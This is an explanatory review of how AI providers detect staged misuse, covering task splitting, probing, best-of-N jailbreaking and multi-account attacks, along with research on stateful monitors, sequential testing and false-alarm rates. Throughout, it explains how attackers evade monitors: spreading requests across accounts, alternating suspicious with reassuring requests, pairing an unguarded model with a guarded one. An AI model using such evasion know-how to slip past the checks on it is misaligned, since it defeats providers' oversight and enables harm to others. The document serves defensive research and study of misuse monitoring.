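# Detecting staged misuse of AI models: split tasks, probing and lessons from payment fraud

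## What staged misuse is and how AI services are monitored

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, forbid some uses and check traffic for signs of them. Staged misuse is an attempt to get past these checks in several steps. A person may divide a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless, or may first test the safeguards with low-stakes requests and attempt the forbidden task once it is clear what gets through. Either way, the provider has to try to recognise a misuser whose requests look acceptable when taken one at a time. Whether it succeeds depends largely on what it retains from earlier requests and how many honest users it is prepared to disturb.

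### Task splitting and probing

Task splitting means dividing a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The research literature calls it a decomposition attack. A task that is merely forbidden can be split the same way. Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI tutor and instructs it never to write their essays. One pupil asks on Monday for the main causes of the First World War, on Tuesday for an opening sentence about alliances, and on the following evenings for help smoothing paragraphs. By Friday the tutor has more or less written the essay, through requests that honest pupils make all the time.

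Probing, by contrast, means making requests to learn what a safeguard blocks while nothing is at stake. For example, a pupil with no essay due asks the tutor for a limerick, then a paragraph about a hamster, then a whole page about an invented king, and notes where the tutor starts refusing. The pupil throws the texts away but uses the refusals to work out how to word next month's request.

Splitting a harmful task into separate requests hides its goal. The user puts every answer into the finished product and, if careful, may never get a refusal. Probing gathers information about the safeguard, and it leaves a record of refusals and flags because nobody can find the safeguard's limits without sometimes crossing them. So a provider has to look for requests that combine into a harmful task to detect splitting, and for an unusual run of rejections to detect probing.

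*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines splitting as turning a harmful goal *h* into requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together achieve *h*, though no single request does. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions. The service must refuse the task when asked for it outright, since otherwise the attacker would have no reason to split it, and the attacker must be unable to finish the task without the service, since otherwise they would have no reason to use it.

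Attackers often have a second model available. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies people who use a weak model without safeguards to split up a task, send the pieces to a strong model with safeguards, and have the weak model assemble the answers. Its real-life example is fraudsters who applied for remote jobs under false identities and had a model draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Such a cover letter looks ordinary when read on its own.

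People can also combine splitting with probing. Sun and colleagues consider attackers who split a task, watch which pieces the service allows, and choose the next request accordingly. These attackers also leave rejections in the logs, though perhaps under several names. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a related technique called best-of-N jailbreaking. A jailbreak is any technique for getting a model past its safeguards, and in this one the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt and hopes that one works. This isn't quite probing, because every variation is already a real attempt, but it leaves a similar pattern in the logs.

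### The layers of defence

Providers combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for the model GPT-6 Astra, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection together with threat disruption. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar combination for Claude Fable 5 and calls it "defense in depth", an old security term.

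The first layer is the model's own refusals. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, so a refusal comes before the user has received anything. But the model can normally see only the current conversation. When Brown and colleagues tested models on hard biosecurity questions in 2025, GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly, but 48% of the smaller questions the weak model had split them into. Models have since become much harder to trick. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But these tests measure whether a model refuses disguised harmful requests, and a well-split task may not contain any.

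Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read requests and replies during a conversation and can stop an answer before it reaches the user. On Fable 5, when a classifier detects a request in a risky area, the request goes to a less capable model and the user is notified. Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably fine. This "safety margin" catches more misuse but also inconveniences more people with harmless requests. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. It added another classifier later that month and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless coding and debugging.

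The notice is fair to honest users, but it also gives probers the yes or no answer they are looking for. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic sorts cyber-related prompts into ones to allow, monitor or block. Monitoring is especially relevant to staged misuse, because a provider can answer a borderline request and still keep a record of it.

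Review after the fact has the widest view of traffic but is the slowest to react. Automated systems, and sometimes people, search stored traffic for patterns that no single exchange contains. This review cannot take back an answer that a misuser already has. It also depends on stored data, so in June 2026 Anthropic began keeping the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had promised no storage. By default no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so when, for example, an automated system has flagged the content. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that human reviewers still help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms.

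Many businesses dislike this storage, and both companies are trying to run the review without holding the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that existing checks for customers without data storage judge each interaction alone, and lists repeated probing and coordination across accounts among the risks that require more context. The system it previews would search related interactions automatically and send OpenAI only a narrow signal about the type of activity. Anthropic's version stores the data in the customer's own cloud and sends flags to the customer's staff. Until that version is ready, some eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to these customers. However, the review of stored data, which is the layer best suited to catching a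 split task, has little data to examine.

The last layer is action against accounts. The provider restricts or closes an account based on what the other layers found. This stops only future requests and does little against someone who has another account ready. The provider can also tighten safeguards without closing the account. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests and gives its monitoring systems more context, so findings from later layers can make the earliest layer stricter.

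The stack can work even if its fast layers are imperfect. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out jailbreaks that get a model to answer all kinds of harmful requests, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. For staged misuse, that plan depends on whether the provider can connect one request to another.

### What a monitor remembers

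A stateless monitor judges each request or conversation on its own. A stateful monitor also uses evidence kept from earlier requests, sessions or accounts. Sun and colleagues write that most language-model services use stateless defences, although OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest providers, plan to move away from them for their strongest models.

A monitor's memory can cover one conversation, one account or many accounts. Within one conversation, a monitor can detect that the tenth request reveals the purpose of the previous nine. It may reread the whole transcript each time or keep a running record of suspicion, and the choice can matter. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that only received more of the history missed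 the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. Memory of this kind ends with the conversation, so the essay-writing pupil escapes it by opening a new chat each evening.

A monitor with account-wide memory would catch that pupil, but not if the pupil borrowed the logins of four classmates. Brown and colleagues describe a defender who stores a user's past requests and answers under a stable identifier and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. Some deployed safeguards already look beyond a single conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that combines safety signals across conversations. OpenAI tests it on conversations about self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals the user's intention.

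To do that, the provider needs a record of requests across many accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) build a monitor that groups similar requests from different users and passes the suspicious groups to a language model, which reads them together. They were partly motivated by an espionage operation that Anthropic uncovered by joining evidence from separate sessions and disclosed in November 2025. Such a monitor tries to reassemble a campaign, meaning all the requests that serve one harmful goal, whichever sessions or accounts they come from.

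Wider memory introduces new errors, because accounts don't correspond one to one with people. One person may hold ten accounts, and a company may have thousands of employees using one. Sun and colleagues point out that a monitor can miss an attack if it splits the steps across several histories, and can mistake harmless requests for parts of a plot if it combines the histories of unrelated users. Data retention periods also limit memory. If a provider deletes unflagged traffic after 30 days, the early steps of a slower campaign are gone by the time the later ones arrive.

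### Measuring a monitor's errors

Take an invented service with 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor that produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 80 of 1,079, or about 7%. More than nine in ten flagged conversations are therefore harmless, even though the monitor flags only 1% of harmless conversations.

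If the same monitor is tested on 100,000 conversations of which half are harmful, its recall and false positive rate stay the same, but its precision rises to nearly 99%. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in real traffic and common in benchmarks, so they leave out measures that shift with the base rate and report recall at a false positive rate capped at 10%. In the invented service, a 10% false positive rate would produce almost 10,000 false flags, and with recall still at 80%, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Sun and colleagues set stricter limits, letting a defence block at most 1% of the harmless requests that resemble pieces of an attack and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Brown and colleagues mix attack conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, which gives base rates of roughly 9% and 1%, both probably much higher than the rate of real misuse.

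False positive rates and recall also depend on what is counted. With a false positive rate of 1% per conversation, a harmless user with 50 conversations would have a 40% chance of at least one flag if such flags fell at random. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught when the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, so a monitor can have perfect recall and still let nearly every attacker finish most of the work.

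Time to detection is the number of steps an attacker completes before the monitor flags the campaign. If the monitor first flags the fifteenth request, the time to detection is 14. When a monitor misses a campaign, Brown and colleagues count the campaign's full length as its time to detection. Otherwise, a monitor that caught only the easy cases could look fast.

A flag can also come too early. Pramod and colleagues give credit only if the first flag falls between when the agent first commits to anything harmful and when the attacker's overall goal is completed. In one of their transcripts, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and finishes stealing data at message 68. A flag at message 71 is too late to help. A flag at message 1 has no evidence behind it, and a monitor that stopped people without evidence would stop many honest ones too.

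Payment fraud is a useful comparison because small tests of stolen cards often precede large theft. *How card testing can reveal emerging fraud and cyber risks* (Baisden, 2026) describes this pattern for the card network Mastercard. Payment systems also have decades of measurements of how much of this fraud their monitors catch and how many honest customers they turn away.

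## Theory: what a sequence of harmless-looking requests can reveal

A provider that checks each answer separately assumes that any harmful content will appear whole in a single answer. Splitting a task across several requests undermines that assumption, and since 2023 several groups of researchers have worked out how badly it fails. Their proofs make a strong case against relying on filters that keep no record of earlier requests. The proofs are much less conclusive about monitors that keep such a record, whose success depends on how much each request reveals about its sender and on how rare misuse is.

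### Why checking answers one at a time fails

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define censorship as a rule that allows a text if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it with something permitted, such as a refusal. Censorship is syntactic if the set depends on wording, as with a list of banned words, and semantic if it depends on meaning, as with a ban on advice about tax fraud. AI providers mostly want semantic censorship.

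By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do. So no filter can separate all harmful code from all harmless code. Strictly, this applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Antivirus software has been useful for decades despite this limit.

Their second result covers texts of limited length. Suppose a user can tell the model to put its answer into any reversible code, and the filter sees only the coded answer. Any innocent-looking text could then be an encoded harmful one, so a consistent filter has to block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code a user describes, which the models of 2023 could not do reliably, and that the filter never sees the request. Deployed classifiers generally read both the request and the answer,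 and Glukhov and colleagues accept that this proof doesn't cover them.

Reading a request doesn't always show whether it is harmful. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, every prompt filter that runs much faster than the model fails to distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. They hide the harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a message that takes a set amount of computation to open. The model has time to open it, but the filter doesn't. They constructed the model for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived, so the theorem gives no failure rate for any real service.

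A user can get a harmful text past a filter by splitting it into harmless pieces. Glukhov and colleagues describe such a text *w* as a structure *S* filled with those pieces, *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ). The user requests each piece in a separate conversation and then assembles them, which they call a mosaic prompt. The filter can classify every piece correctly and still fail, because it has no access to the structure or the other pieces. A syntactic filter fails in the same way, even in the extreme case where it permits only two outputs, because the user can have the model spell out a forbidden text in binary, one digit per conversation.

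Splitting a task into harmless-looking requests works only for a user who knows how the parts fit together, so it mainly helps people who know this but can't make the parts themselves. For example, a model will supply every letter of the alphabet, but nobody could arrange the letters into a forbidden text without already having the text. A provider could prevent splitting by allowing only pre-approved requests and answers and checking every combination, but the model could then only return stored answers. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where access controls and user monitoring are standard tools. Monitoring is compatible with their argument because a system that stores earlier requests can check a new request against at least some of the other parts.

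### Measuring leaked information

If no single answer is harmful, a count of refused answers is a poor measure of safety. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much closer an attacker gets to the answer of a forbidden question. Where *p* is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer, the leak is:

*p*(after) × log [*p*(after) / *p*(before)]

With natural logarithms, an attacker who goes from 10% to 90% confidence gains about 1.98, while one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% gains only about 0.02, although both have become nine times as confident. Weighting by final confidence makes sense because an attacker who is only 0.9% confident has learned little of use.

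The test used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model attacked a larger one, with a filter on both requests and answers. When the small model was Mistral-7B, splitting the biology questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak called PAIR. Splitting also triggered fewer flags, 0.34 per attack compared with 1.15, with about six exchanges in a typical attack. It leaked more in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral-7B on chemistry could easily have been chance.

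The obvious defence is to set a budget for how much information the answers can leak in total. If a provider can guarantee that no answer leaks more than ε, then *k* answers leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for dependence between the answers, which is zero if they are independent. Glukhov and colleagues took the idea from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about people that limits how much each release can reveal and adds up the total. Deleting names had not been enough to protect people, because researchers could still identify them from combinations of the remaining details.

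Enforcing this budget would severely reduce an AI service's usefulness. The mechanism that Glukhov and colleagues analyse returns the model's real answer with some probability and a blank otherwise. Suppose the worst possible answer leaks one unit, and the provider wants to leak no more than one unit over 20 independent requests. Each answer then has a budget of 0.05 units, so the mechanism must withhold 19 answers out of 20. Honest users subject to the same mechanism lose 95% of the model's value. A more general theorem limits what honest users can learn under any such mechanism, and the limit is tightest for those whose questions come closest to forbidden ones, so a vaccine researcher would presumably lose more than a novelist.

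These bounds cover the worst case over all attackers and all sets of requests, and they assume that the mechanism keeps no record of earlier conversations. A provider that could recognise 20 requests as coming from one person might answer the first few freely and become stricter as the total grew. This is a good theoretical reason to keep records across conversations, provided the person doesn't use a separate identity for each request.

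### Combining a safe model with an unsafe one

Attackers do not need to get everything from one service, and many have a weak model without safeguards. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that many harmful tasks consist of a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The attacker gives the hard part to the capable, guarded model and the easy part to the weak one. The analysis applies only to attackers with limited abilities of their own, since someone who could already do the task would gain nothing.

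In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, the task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded and Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting the task and giving all the parts to the same model barely helped, so the gain came from combining the models. The gain was smaller when the weak model was already fairly good, as with Mistral 7B, which rose from 24% to 50%. GPT-4 judged success and a model wrote the programming problems, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

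Brown and colleagues use this comparison to define misuse uplift as the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with the strong model's help, minus the share that the weak model completes alone. On their biosecurity questions, which they had filtered so that weak models did little better than guess, attackers who split the questions for GPT-5 got 45% to 51% right, compared with 19% for the best jailbreak. *Magnet* (2026), however, reports that splitting requests across sessions worked on many families of models but brought little gain on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, at least in the two scenarios tested.

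Monitoring is difficult because the attacker can run the weak model, which does the harmful step, on their own computer. The provider then sees only the hard, harmless half of the work and never receives the most incriminating request.

### How evidence accumulates

The remaining requests may still provide evidence that a user is harmful. Suppose one user in 10,000 is harmful, so the odds of harm start at 1 to 9,999. Each request multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a harmful user would send it divided by the probability that an honest user would. If every request has a ratio of 2, harm becomes more likely than not at the 14th request, when the odds have been multiplied by 16,384 and the probability of harm is about 62%. If every request has a ratio of 1.2, it takes 51 requests.

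| Likelihood ratio per request | Requests until harm is more likely than not | Probability for the busiest account if the user spreads them over five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 1.5 | 23 | 0.08% |
| 1.2 | 51 | 0.07% |
| 1.05 | 189 | 0.06% |

The last column shows why attackers use several accounts. If an attacker spreads 14 requests over five accounts, each account sends about three, which multiplies its odds by 8. This raises its probability to only about 0.08%, too low for any sensible provider to act on. Because evidence multiplies, dividing it among five accounts leaves each with roughly the fifth root of the total, however strong the individual requests are.

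Even the first row is optimistic, because it assumes that all 14 requests carry the signal. Suppose instead that a suspicious feature appears in 20% of harmful users' requests and 10% of honest users'. Its presence still doubles the odds of harm, but each request without it lowers them by about a ninth. A typical harmful user would then need to send about 200 requests before harm became more likely than not. Attackers can also weaken the signal by splitting a task into more pieces. Brown and colleagues found that this makes the requests look more like ordinary questions, so the monitor gets more requests with less evidence in each.

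A monitor also needs a rule for when to stop watching and decide. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) supplied the standard one, the sequential probability ratio test. The monitor multiplies the likelihood ratios as requests arrive. It flags the user if the product rises above an upper threshold, clears the user if the product falls below a lower one, and otherwise waits for the next request. The provider sets the thresholds from the error rates it will accept. To catch 99% of harmful users while flagging about 1% of honest ones, it would set the upper threshold at 0.99/0.01, or 99, and the lower one at 1/99.

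The test suits long-term monitoring because the chance that an honest user's product ever passes 100 is at most 1%, no matter how many requests the user sends. A monitor that judges each conversation separately has no such limit, because its false flags accumulate over conversations.

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applies Wald's test to probing on computer networks. Attackers often try many addresses on a network to find a vulnerable machine, and most of these attempts fail because the attackers don't know which machines exist. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of an honest visitor's connections succeed, and 20% of a scanner's. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the visitor is a scanner by four, and each success divides them by four, so four failures in a row pass the threshold of 99. In a day's traffic at one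 laboratory, the test caught all 122 scanners that the existing system had found. It wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently honest visitors, 29 of which were web crawlers and proxies.

AI providers are unlikely to do as well, because a failed connection is far stronger evidence than an ordinary-looking question, and because about 39% of the outside machines that contacted that laboratory were already known to be bad. If one user in 10,000 is harmful, a product of 99 raises the probability that a user is harmful to only about 1%. Wald's thresholds control how often the monitor errs on each kind of user, but when harmful users are rare, most of the users it flags can still be harmless.

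Someone who buys or steals an account with a long honest history also inherits its evidence of innocence. To detect a change in behaviour quickly, the monitor can stop the running product from falling below a fixed floor. But then Wald's guarantee no longer holds, and an honest user who stays long enough will set off a false alarm.

### When requests are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if requests are independent, meaning that among harmful users, and likewise among honest ones, one request doesn't predict the next. Real requests are rarely independent. A nurse who asks one question about overdoses may well ask a dozen more that evening. If 14 requests, each with a ratio of 2, all follow from one project, they amount to a single piece of evidence. The probability that the user is harmful is then about 0.02%, but multiplying the ratios gives 62%, which would make anyone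 with an intense interest in one slightly sensitive subject look guilty.

Jung and colleagues point out that when observations depend on one another, the monitor has to use the joint probability of the whole sequence, which is much harder to estimate. They also describe a scanner that alternates exactly between live and dead addresses, so that its product keeps going up and down without ever reaching either threshold. A misuser could try the same thing by alternating suspicious requests with reassuring ones.

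Dependence between requests can also hide evidence. When a pupil splits an essay over a week, each request has a ratio of about 1, so their product is also about 1. Yet few honest pupils would make that whole series of requests for a single essay. A monitor that adds up suspicion request by request will therefore miss a perfectly split task, however long its memory is. Detecting the task requires reading the requests together, which takes a lot of computation because a million requests contain about 500 billion pairs.

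### When accounts cannot be linked

So far, the monitor has been able to link a user's requests, even when the user spreads them over five accounts. Sun and colleagues ask what a defender could detect in principle if attackers can always open accounts that the provider can't connect. Their hypothetical defender has the full history, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each answer provides. They compare two cases. In the first, three accounts ask for three pieces and one person collects the answers. In the second, three strangers happen to ask for the same pieces. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can tell the two apart.

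To stop a harmful task, the defender must block at least one of the pieces it needs. If honest users ask for the same piece in the same way, the defender has to block them equally often. For example, suppose 91 harmful tasks need 365 pieces in total, and honest users make one request for each piece. Stopping every attack means blocking 91 of the 365 honest requests, about 25%, and stopping half of them means blocking about 12.5%. A provider that blocked only 1% of these honest requests would stop about 4% of attacks.

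If honest requests for a sensitive piece keep coming from the same established customers and attackers arrive through new accounts, the provider can hold back new accounts while turning away few honest users. This defence is weaker if attackers can retry. If the service blocks 90% of attempts at a piece and judges each attempt independently, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it. Attackers also learn from every block which approaches work, while the provider never finds out whether it blocked an attacker or an honest user.

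The proof doesn't cover information from outside the request log. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks, a real cost for each new account and control over how people can use the answers. All three would burden honest users too, and the first would reduce their privacy somewhat. The result also concerns the worst case, in which nothing links an attacker's requests. Careless attackers leave such links when they reuse an account or a distinctive phrase.

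### Rare misuse and false alarms

Even if a monitor links related requests perfectly, most of its alerts can be false because harmful cases are rare. In a million cases, of which 100 are harmful, a monitor with 66% recall and a 1.5% false positive rate would raise 66 true alerts and about 15,000 false ones, giving a precision of about 0.4%. For half of the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0066%, or one false alert per 15,000 harmless cases. Catching all 100 harmful cases at the original false positive rate would raise precision to only 0.7%, while halving the false positive rate and keeping recall at 66% would raise it to 0.9%.

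Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI services did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for this network, though the best came close to the target of one in 100,000.

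Axelsson also inferred from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. He mentions an old burglars' saying that the best time to get past an alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

In his calculation, ten log records count as one event. Larger units, such as whole accounts, give a monitor fewer chances to flag an honest user by mistake, but gathering enough evidence on each unit takes longer, and the attacker keeps collecting answers in the meantime.

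### Screening, review and response

Very few monitors could achieve one false alarm in 15,000 in a single step, but using two steps makes it more feasible. The monitor above can serve as a cheap first screen that sends about 15,000 of the million cases to a slower reviewer, either a stronger model or a person. The base rate among these cases is 0.4% instead of 0.01%. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the harmful cases and wrongly confirms 0.4% of the harmless ones, the result is 59 true alerts and 60 false ones. The reviewer's false positive rate can be about 60 times higher than a single monitor's would have to be, and the provider pays for careful review of only 1.5% of traffic.

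These calculations make the arrangement look slightly better than it is, because they assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the screen's. In practice, the harmless cases that the screen wrongly flags are likely to be the ones that look worst to anybody. Review also can't recover the 34 harmful cases that the screen missed, so it makes sense to set the screen to flag as many cases as the reviewers can handle. Ball and colleagues' theorem also suggests that a screen that uses much less computing power than the model may miss things that the model can interpret.

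A provider's response should depend on how sure it is of misuse. After screening, there are about 227 innocent cases for every harmful one. Closing all those accounts would make sense only if stopping one misuser were worth wrongly shutting out 227 honest people. Keeping their records a little longer, or sending their cases to a better reviewer, would harm those people far less. If misuse is as likely as not, a provider might ask for a step-up check, an extra proof of identity requested only when an action looks risky, which could also help to link accounts. The provider should have much stronger evidence before closing an account permanently.

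Unlike a visible block, extra logging and closer review reveal nothing to a prober. They are therefore the better choice while the evidence is still weak, unless the next answer would be dangerous enough in itself that the provider can't wait for stronger evidence.

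## Experiments on monitors that follow one user

In most experiments on detecting split tasks, the monitor can see every request from a single user, which makes detection easier. Under those conditions, monitors with memory catch many split tasks they would miss by judging each request alone. But they also flag a lot of harmless activity, and few of the attackers in these tests tried hard to avoid detection.

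### Rereading a conversation

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) had a monitor reread the conversation after each request. Their data set, DecomposedHarm, splits harmful tasks for AI agents into series of requests that look harmless, and people checked the resulting series. Pramod and colleagues reuse its agent tasks, 582 harmful series and 583 harmless ones. A typical harmful series has seven requests, and the one that makes the harmful goal achievable is marked. In 479 of the 582 series this is the last request, so the monitor has usually read all the others before it has to act.

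The monitor estimates the probability that the user's requests so far serve a harmful goal, and stops the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues count an attack as caught if the monitor stops the conversation at or before the marked request. They compared ten models as monitors. A small model given worked examples, or told to reason before answering, did better than dedicated reasoning models and cost much less. Random harmless requests between the steps made the attacks harder to recognise.

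DecomposedHarm contains only the user's side of each conversation. To get complete transcripts, Pramod and colleagues used the open model Gemma 4 to generate the agent's side and simulate its tool outputs. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including other kinds of attack and harmless controls. One of their measures is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

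With Gemma 4 as the monitor too, and a false positive rate of at most 10%, the results on split tasks were:

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging its overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
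| Quotes that another model call picks from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor in the first row saw only one message at a time, yet it caught 78%. This is surprising because such a monitor should do little better than chance on perfectly split tasks. Many of the tasks probably aren't split very well. Gemma 4 had access to the attacker's goal when it wrote the agent's part, and in 312 of 512 labelled transcripts the agent did something concretely harmful before it got to the final goal. If an agent writes that it is logging in with stolen passwords, for example, a monitor can flag the message with almost no context.

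Pramod and colleagues ran both kinds of monitor on nine models, and the monitor that read the whole conversation still had the higher AUC on every one, by 0.03 to 0.09. They also inserted a harmless request into about half of the gaps between steps, which adds about three requests to a typical task. Recall fell by only one to five percentage points, though a patient attacker could insert many more requests.

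A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it scores. In a prompt injection attack, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through an email or web page instead of coming from the user. The monitor that scored overall intent had an AUC of only 0.52 on these attacks, because the harmful text was present whether or not the agent followed it. Scoring the agent's latest action raised the AUC to 0.99 and barely reduced performance on split tasks.

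Rereading takes much more computation as conversations grow. In a 30-message conversation, about the average length here, reading each message once takes 30 readings, while rereading everything after each new message takes 465. Small models can reduce the computation, and even one with 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.94 on split tasks. Long reasoning helped little, if at all. On the open model Qwen3.6, it multiplied the text that the monitor wrote by 38 to 113 and slightly lowered the AUC. On Gemma 4, it multiplied the text by 49 to 80 and brought a small gain.

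Attackers who adapt to the monitor may not do much better inside one conversation. In 2026, Brown and colleagues had six testers spend two months attacking their monitor, which also links activity across accounts. The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within a single conversation. But with only 29 sessions, the true miss rate could be around 10%.

### When the first flag comes

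The last column of the table above shows how often the first flag fell inside what Pramod and colleagues call the harm window, the time between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. Most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the split tasks, but their first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of them. Nearly all the other flags came too early. Flags came too late in at most 3% of the tasks.

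An early flag is an unusual kind of failure because it still stops an attack by a real misuser. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags. In 18 cases, the agent was preparing for harm, for example by drafting a fraudulent email to send later, and their labelling rules don't count a draft as harmful. In two cases, the label was probably a few steps late. The remaining flag had no basis.

The monitor that judged overall intent also lost credit because it often flagged the user's request, just one message before the agent agreed to it and the window opened. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its share of well-timed flags rose from 17% to 41%.

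So the harm window probably makes these monitors look less useful than they are. It does highlight a real difficulty, because honest people also draft emails to all staff and look up employees' addresses. Some of the benchmark's harmless tasks even open with nearly the same request as a harmful one. A monitor that reacts to preparation will stop some of these people, and these false alarms make up part of a 10% false positive rate.

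Two problems make these numbers less certain. First, Pramod and colleagues picked the best threshold for each measure using the same transcripts on which they reported results. When they set the threshold beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average for Gemma 4, although recall barely changed. Second, the labels for where harm began are uncertain. Two AI models independently labelled 40 transcripts and chose the same message in only 27.

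The 10% limit itself is a more serious problem for a provider. Pramod and colleagues also tried a limit of 2% with their three main Gemma 4 monitors on both split tasks and prompt injection. In five of the six combinations, no usable threshold existed because more than 2% of the harmless transcripts received the highest possible suspicion score, and raising the threshold can't separate transcripts with the same score.

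### Remembering an account's most suspicious requests

To follow a user who opens a new conversation for each step, a monitor has to carry evidence between conversations, but it can't carry everything because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown and colleagues studied what to keep, using a method for producing test questions called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses.

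A fair test needs questions that an attacker would have a reason to split. An existing set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, WMDP, doesn't provide them, because two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones and then filtered the 4,800 results in three steps:

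1. They kept 4,042 questions on which several strong models with weaker safeguards agreed about the answer, as a sign that a correct answer existed.
2. From these they kept the 1,227 that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused.
3. They then kept only questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five attempts, which left 50 about biology and some about cybersecurity.

Splitting raised GPT-5's score on these 50 biosecurity questions from 1.3% to 50.6%. The set is small, and agreement between models is a weaker standard than an expert's answer key.

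Brown and colleagues split both the refused questions and ordinary WMDP questions, then tested whether a classifier could tell which pieces came from the refused ones. This is a demanding test because the harmless pieces also come from questions about hazardous subjects. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier that was given one request at a time, had an AUC of 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the attack data raised these to 0.76 and 0.89, so splitting remained harder to detect even when the classifier had seen examples from the same attacker.

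The simplest memory holds up to about 100 of the user's most recent requests. It worked well when half the requests were harmful. When the attacker mixed in many harmless requests, these pushed the earlier harmful steps out of memory, and the defence failed.

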